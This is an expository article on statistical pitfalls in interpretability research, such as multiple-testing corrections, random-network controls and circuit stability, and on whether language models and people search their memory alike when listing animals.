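| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | no |

The second result misses its own threshold but still counts as significant because the third meets the threshold for its rank. Without a correction, four results would have been significant.

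Controlling the false discovery rate limits the average share of false discoveries over many hypothetical repetitions of a study, and the share in any one study can be higher. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls this rate among features extracted from a model's activations, but it overstates the guarantee when it suggests that researchers can report that at most 10 percent of its 129 discoveries are false.

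The correction also doesn't fix errors in the original p-values. If they were calculated by treating 100 lists from one prompt as 100 independent tests of a general claim, the corrected values have the same fault. Correcting a p-value of $10^{-20}$ for 20 layers makes no practical difference. The correction covers only the tests that a researcher includes, not the other steering strengths, category tables or J-space sizes that the researcher could have tried. It also doesn't reduce the inflated estimate of the effect at the best layer.

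### Comparisons with random networks

A correction for multiple tests can't show what a significant result means, either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the difference between significance and meaning with a BERT model whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and compared its activations with the sentiment of the sentences. Many correlations had p-values below 0.05, but they were weak, and a correction would probably remove them.

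A strong effect is harder to interpret when a random network also produces it. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the activations of the trained BERT than on those of 100 random copies, but only in the middle layers. The vectors for individual tokens already carry much of the information about parts of speech, and random layers preserve it.

A third experiment separated the two sources. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, then repeated this after randomising every layer but keeping the trained token vectors. The token vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38 percent. The trained model's last layers explained clearly more than the random layers did.

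This last design would suit animal lists well. Trained token vectors probably place sharks near dolphins, so a probe might still detect a change of subject in a network with random layers on top of those vectors. If its AUC came close to the 0.87 that Leckie and colleagues found at the animal itself, most of their result would reflect word similarity rather than a search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such controls take little compute, since none requires retraining the model.

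An effect can also pass one check and fail a more specific one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined how three open models explain themselves and found several statistics that seemed to support a mechanism. However, none of the models met the paper's standard for specificity, and each failed for a different reason.

### When several explanations fit

Even unlimited data may not single out one explanation, a problem that statisticians call non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off just one of them doesn't change the output, so A alone, B alone and both together explain the behaviour equally well. Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. But forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the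 output to 1, which wouldn't happen if B alone determined it. The same test on B rules out A alone.

A model could have two mechanisms for switching categories, one that makes it less likely to name animals in the current category and one that makes it more likely to name animals outside it. A researcher who blocked only one might wrongly conclude that it plays no part in switching, because the other could still produce the switch.

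Explanations can also change with small changes in the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched three small models for circuits, the sets of internal connections that matter most for a task. They repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56 percent of the connections found in either. The overlap was 80 percent when they reworded the prompts, but in some cases it fell below 10 percent when they changed the search settings. Some of these circuits had fewer than ten connections, so replacing one or two could lower the overlap a lot. Méloux and colleagues note that this instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since noise could also be the cause.

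They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 80 percent. For switching, a researcher could learn the steering direction from many resampled sets of lists and measure how closely the directions agree. If two halves of the data gave very different directions, the direction used for steering would be only one of several that work.

### Which variations researchers have tried

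The table compares the variations that would test generality with what studies of list recall have covered.

| Variation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Other categories, such as foods or tools | Leckie and colleagues and Lacosse and colleagues used only animals; Yan and Jia traced cities, songs and films, but only three answers at a time |
| Other wordings | One basic list-writing prompt in each of the two animal studies |
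| Other languages | English only in both |
| Base models, before instruction tuning | None; both used instruction-tuned models |
| Sampling temperature | Internal measurements on models' own lists only at 0.9; finished lists from 0 to 1 |
| Names of several tokens | Matched by first token, and left out of the steering directions |
| Reasoning models | Some finished lists of words by letter; no internal measurements of switching |
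| Larger models | Finished lists from models of up to 70 billion parameters; internal measurements up to 70 billion on human lists, but only up to 9 billion on models' own lists |

The most informative test of a general switching signal would be to train a probe on animal lists and apply it unchanged to lists of foods or tools. The probe in Leckie and colleagues' study did generalise to new categories of animals, but those lists were still about animals and had the same format. If the probe's direction also predicted and changed switching in lists of tools, list-specific and animal-specific explanations would both become much less likely.

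Temperature is easier to test. It changes which lists the model writes and how many of the switches happen by chance during sampling, though it doesn't affect the activations for a given text. A probe trained on lists written at a temperature of 0.9 should therefore be tested on lists written at other temperatures.

A model's size can change the result. Acharya and colleagues tested how well a probe could identify a word's last letter from either the word's own tokens or the end of a question about it. The probe did better on the word's tokens in Qwen3-0.6B, but better on the end of the question in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. This change with size occurred only in the later layers. Testing only the smallest models would have led to the wrong conclusion about where larger ones carry this information.

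Current frontier systems differ from those two models much more than the two differ from each other. Leckie and colleagues studied five models, all from 2024, and leave open whether the same dynamics occur in frontier models. Today's leading systems are far more capable and often write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could plan their categories in words before listing any animals. Their weights are also closed, so outside researchers can't record their activations. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a developer can apply the J-lens to a large commercial model, but in its word-list experiments the model read the lists rather than writing them. Outside researchers could still repeat the study on larger open models, since ready-made lenses exist for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

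### A checklist for reading a study

- How many prompts, models and categories does the result cover, as opposed to lists or steps?
- How large is the effect in plain units such as the switch rate, and how much does it vary between prompts and models?
- Did the researchers choose the layer, the steering strength and the number of tokens without using the data they report?
- Does the correction for multiple tests include every analysis they tried?
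- Does the effect exceed what shuffled labels, random directions and networks with randomised layers produce?
- Do resampled lists lead to the same direction or circuit?
- Would a different explanation predict the same results, and did any experiment test it?

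## Judging whether models and people search in the same way

An effect can hold across prompts, models and categories and still have little to do with how people search their memory. Leckie and colleagues draw three parallels between their results and human ones. People pause at switches, and models are less certain there. Brain activity rises through a cluster, and so does the models' position along a switch direction. Category words also seem to help both people and models reach a category's members. Leckie and colleagues leave open whether these similarities are superficial or deep. The answer depends on how closely the human and model results match in each case, and on whether any model trained on human text would show the same pattern.

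### Longer pauses and lower certainty

When people name animals, they pause longer when switching between clusters than when moving within one, but perhaps only because the two animals are less alike. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Trajectories through semantic spaces in schizophrenia and the relationship to ripple bursts*. They asked 52 people, half of whom had schizophrenia, to name animals for five minutes. The researchers grouped the animals by the similarity of their word vectors, then predicted each pause from the distance between the two animals, their position in the list and whether they were in different groups. Switching groups lengthened the pause in both patients and controls, even with distance and position held constant. Some of this extra time could still come from distance if very large steps slow people down disproportionately.

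Leckie and colleagues report no such adjustment for distance in their models, and any good text predictor, whether or not it searches, will assign a lower probability to an unrelated animal. The human pause is harder to explain without a search, because people must be spending that time on something.

The parallel would be stronger if measurements from a model predicted how long individual pauses last. Lacosse and colleagues leave this to future work. They also suggest that a transformer's step-by-step processing may mirror human processing, citing *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* by Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025). A researcher could test that idea on human lists by extending the regression:

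$$\log \text{RT} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{surprisal} + b_2\,\text{distance} + b_3\,\text{position} + b_4\,\text{switch} + b_5\,\text{depth}$$

RT is the pause before a person names an animal, and depth is the first layer at which a lens ranks that animal in its top ten. If $b_5$ is positive, the layers contain information about human timing that the final probabilities lack. If $b_4$ stays positive, people take extra time at switches, and nothing measured in the model explains that extra time. The regression should also include word frequency, since rare names may both slow people down and appear at later layers in a model.

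### Activity that rises before a switch

*Neural evidence of switch processes during semantic and phonetic foraging* (Lundin, Brown and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct neural evidence that switching is a separate process. Thirty people named words from a category, or words beginning with a certain letter, while an MRI scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers identified switches from computed similarity between words and from the participants' own judgements. The hippocampus, which helps form long-term memories, and the posterior cerebellum, at the back of the brain, were more active at switches than at other steps. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for response times and the distance between words. Activity in both regions also rose within clusters until the switch.

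In a random walk, a switch is only a long step, so any extra activity at switches should disappear once distance and time are held constant. Lundin and colleagues therefore conclude that their findings support strategic foraging. The argument depends on how well the distance measures capture what makes a step hard, because any difficulty they miss would look like a switching process. In Neuroscience News' *Schizophrenia Insights*, Lundin described the result more cautiously as "some evidence that these cognitive search processes are meaningfully distinct".

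The gradual rise could also come from people silently rejecting repeats. A random walk returns more and more often to animals already named before it leaves a group. Rejecting these repeats could make the brain work harder towards the end of a cluster, even if it isn't monitoring what is left. Rejecting repeats would also lengthen the pauses, so the rise should shrink when pause length is held constant.

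Leckie and colleagues also cite Nour and colleagues as evidence of hippocampal "ripple bursts" during switching, but that study didn't record brain activity during the fluency task. It measured ripples, brief bursts of high-frequency activity, while people rested after learning sequences of pictures, typically the day after they had listed animals. People with stronger ripples adjusted more to the task, relying more on meaning for animals and more on spelling for words beginning with "p". This difference between people doesn't show what happens before a switch.

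*Foraging in conceptual spaces* reports recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains during a fluency task. Theta power, the strength of a slow rhythm in the hippocampus, increased while the patients searched for words. Electrodes track the timing of brain activity far more precisely than MRI does, so this method could show whether a signal comes before a switch.

Results from brain stimulation complicate accounts of the cerebellum's role. In *Prefrontal and Cerebellar Contributions to Semantic Memory Retrieval*, Kubinec, Rovný and colleagues (2026) gave 149 people either a weak current through the scalp, aimed at the right posterior cerebellum or the left prefrontal cortex, or a sham treatment. In one task, participants responded to each cue word with the first word that came to mind. In the other, they responded with an unrelated word. Cerebellar stimulation impaired performance on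 the first task, especially when the cue had an obvious associate. Prefrontal stimulation impaired performance on the second and made related words intrude more often.

Giving the first associate resembles a step within a cluster, and finding an unrelated word resembles a switch between clusters. This comparison suggests that the cerebellum matters more for staying in a cluster and the prefrontal cortex for leaving it. However, the study involved single responses, and Kubinec and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of stimulation would help. Staying may also take effort, since *An investigation of the cognitive and neural correlates of semantic memory search* found that activity in the brain's executive control network predicted clustering in a free-association task.

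The model's signal is measured along a direction that a probe learned by separating switches from other steps, whereas MRI measures changes in blood flow across a whole brain region. Both signals rise, but accurate prediction also requires a rising signal in the model. Suppose that 40 percent of human clusters that reach a second animal end there, as do 50 percent of those that reach a third and 60 percent of those that reach a fourth. A model that predicts such lists accurately must raise its probability of leaving the cluster from 40 percent at the comma after the second animal to 60 percent at the comma after the fourth, so some quantity in its activations must also rise. This would be true whether the people who wrote the lists were foraging in memory or walking through it at random.

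### Category words and their members

In a priming experiment, people respond to a word after seeing or hearing another, and a related first word usually makes the response faster. Leckie and colleagues cite three such studies as evidence that a word like "river" makes it easier to retrieve "crocodile", and conclude that retrieving an item depends on activating its category. The oldest, *Semantic priming and retrieval from lexical memory* (Neely, 1977), concerns two ways the first word might work: activation that spreads automatically to related words, and attention, which has limited capacity. Only attention directed at a category resembles a decision to search there, since spreading activation would be just as compatible with a random walk.

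In these experiments, the researcher supplies the category word and measures its effect. The rise of labels such as "water" in a model's activations is a different kind of observation, since nobody supplied the label. Steering with a label is closer to these experiments, and it often moved Gemma-2-9B into the target category. However, "water" and "shark" often occur in the same texts, so even a simple program that builds word vectors from such texts would link them.

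In Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, category names helped students recall words from more categories but not more words from each, which suggests a more demanding comparison. A researcher could add a word such as "river" to a model's prompt and measure separately how often the model starts naming river animals and how many it names each time. If the model relies on simple word association, both should increase, because "river" stays in the text and continues to make related animals more likely. If only the first increased, the model would match people in a way that word association doesn't readily explain.

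### What kind of similarity

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels. Two systems can be alike at one level and different at another. For example, an abacus and a pocket calculator both add, but they do it in different ways.

| Level | Question | People listing animals | A language model listing animals |
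|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why? | Name as many animals as possible in the time allowed | Continue the text in a way that training made likely |
| Algorithmic | What information does it use, and in what steps? | Two alternating cues, or a random walk | Unknown; perhaps it raises many candidates and suppresses repeats |
| Implementational | What physically carries out the steps? | Hippocampus, cerebellum, prefrontal cortex and other regions | Attention heads and MLP layers |

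Several procedures can produce clustered lists, so the lists alone can't show, at any level, whether models and people search in the same way. The marginal value theorem belongs to the computational level because it defines the best time to leave a patch but not how a searcher finds that time. Pauses and priming narrow down the possible algorithms. Brain imaging mainly concerns implementation, though Lundin and colleagues also use it to argue about the algorithm.

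Results from inside a model are harder to classify. "Adding a certain direction at layer 26 raises the switch rate" describes the implementation. It describes the algorithm only once researchers know what the direction represents, such as how little is left in the category or how unlikely the next word should be. A residual stream does not resemble a hippocampus, so a deep similarity would have to be in the algorithm, with both systems tracking the same quantities and using them in the same way. None of the three parallels has established this.

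### Similar pressures or borrowed patterns

People and models may search alike because they face similar problems. Both have to produce many items, one at a time and without repeats, from a store in which related items are closely linked. In such a store, the last item produced is a useful cue for the next one until most of the items related to it have been produced.

Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, describe a convergence of this kind for free recall, in which people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. Psychologists explain free recall with a model called Context Maintenance and Retrieval (CMR). In CMR, each studied word becomes linked to a slowly changing mental context. Recalling the word brings its context back, which in turn helps to bring back words studied around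 the same time. Engineers working on machine translation arrived at a similar mechanism while trying to improve translations. Their network stores its internal state $h_i$ after reading each word, and during output mixes those states according to their similarity to its current state $h_j$:

$$\alpha_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,h_i, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{h_j^\top h_i}}{\sum_k e^{h_j^\top h_k}}$$

Salvatore and Zhang show that this attention step corresponds mathematically to the return of context in CMR. When they trained such a network by reinforcement learning to do well at free recall, it learned the recall pattern that earlier work had derived as optimal for CMR.

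This is good evidence that pressure to perform can lead to a human-like design. But these were recurrent networks, which predate transformers, and the words they recalled had just been in their input. Language models also lack one of the pressures in the fluency task, because switching takes them no extra time. A closer test would reward a model for the number of different animals it names within a fixed amount of computation, and check whether its clusters and switches become more human-like as it improves.

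The other reading is that models reproduce the patterns in human text through a different process from the one people use. The fan effect shows how this can happen. People are slower to retrieve a fact about a person or place when they have learned many other facts about it. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of facts such as "The lawyer is in the park", then asked about facts from the list and new combinations of the same people and places. When they increased the number of facts per person or place from 1 to 20 in an extended version, the models still recognised nearly all the studied facts but wrongly accepted more and more of the new combinations.

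Models and people both show a fan effect, but in different measurements. In one human experiment that Cao and colleagues describe, learning more facts about a concept slowed people's recognition without lowering their eventual accuracy, though another experiment also found lower accuracy. Cao and colleagues consider the models' pattern close to what ACT-R, a theory of human memory, predicts, but they don't assume that their measure of the models' evidence works like activation in ACT-R. The models also did not show the human tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list best.

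Another difference is that language models retrieve sequences in a way that looks more like recall in strict order than like human memory for events, according to Indiana University's *LLMs and Episodic memory*. Induction heads are likely part of the reason. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

The simpler explanation of the three parallels is that models borrow patterns from human text, since predicting that text accurately accounts for most of what researchers have seen. But the best way to predict the results of a search may be to carry out something like that search, so this explanation doesn't rule out a human-like search. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only where imitating human lists would produce different animals from searching well.

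### A test for foraging against a random walk

No internal result yet shows whether a model forages or walks at random. A loss of candidates before a switch would not distinguish the two, because a model trained entirely on lists from a random walk would also need to track the remaining candidates. The fewer pets the walk has left to visit, the more likely its next new animal is to come from another category, so the model has to take the remaining pets into account to predict that animal accurately.

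A better test would reorder the animals in the earlier part of a list. The researcher takes six pets, six birds and six sea animals and writes them in two orders, one with three runs of six and one with nine runs of two. Both versions continue with "cow, pig, goat," and the researcher measures the probability that the next animal is not a farm animal. The numbers below are invented.

| How the next animal is chosen | Probability of leaving after runs of six | After runs of two |
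|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Foraging, with an average based on earlier clusters | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Copying the pattern of the list | 0.20 | 0.65 |

A random walk depends only on the current animal and the animals already named, which are the same in both versions, so it predicts no difference between them. A forager that has found long runs elsewhere should expect more from a new patch and leave the farm animals sooner. A model that merely continues the pattern should stay longer after long runs. If the model leaves sooner in one version than in the other, the researcher can swap the two versions' values along the switch direction at the last comma. If the difference in leaving follows the swapped values, the direction helps carry the model's record of earlier clusters.

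Even if the probabilities were equal, the model could still be foraging with a fixed standard for when to leave a category. To test for this, the researcher could suppress some of the farm animals the model hasn't yet named and check whether it leaves the category more often than removing those options would cause by itself.

The test needs calibration because copying and foraging could cancel each other out. A researcher could train small transformers on lists from a known random walk and from a known forager, then check that the test distinguishes the two kinds of transformer. People could continue the same two lists, but reading eighteen animals gives them no experience of how easily those animals come to mind, so their results would be better evidence about pattern copying than about foraging.

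### Predicting and assisting human recall

A model can be useful for studying human search even if it searches differently. According to Leckie and colleagues, a second study from 2026 shows that language models can work with people on the fluency task and improve their recall. That study, *Artificial intelligence models can predict and collaboratively modulate human memory search* by Lacosse and colleagues, has been accepted by PNAS.

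*Facilitating cognitive synergy*, an earlier conference abstract by Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues, proposes to test whether a person paired with a model can avoid collaborative inhibition and do better than individuals or human pairs. Collaborative inhibition means that people who recall together usually do worse than the same number of people working alone. Suppose two people each name 35 animals alone, and 15 animals are on both lists. Together they have 55 different animals, but if they had worked as a pair they might have reached only 45, because each person's answers disrupt the other's search.

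The total for such a pair is weak evidence about human memory, since the model could supply most of the animals. A fair comparison would count only the animals the person names and would include a partner that makes random suggestions. *Improving Memory Search Through Model-Based Cue Selection* presents a computational model of how cues affect memory search and tests it with a similar control. The 195 young adults in the study recalled significantly more items with the cue the model ranked best than with the one it ranked worst. This shows that the model could distinguish better cues from worse ones, but part of the gap could be due to bad cues impairing recall.

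To give this sort of help successfully, a model must predict what a person will recall next, or when the person is about to get stuck. Doing so would be evidence that its training captured regularities in human search, but it would not show that the model finds its own animals in the same way. A table of how often each animal follows every other in thousands of human lists could also predict people's next answers and suggest a new category at a good moment, without searching for anything.
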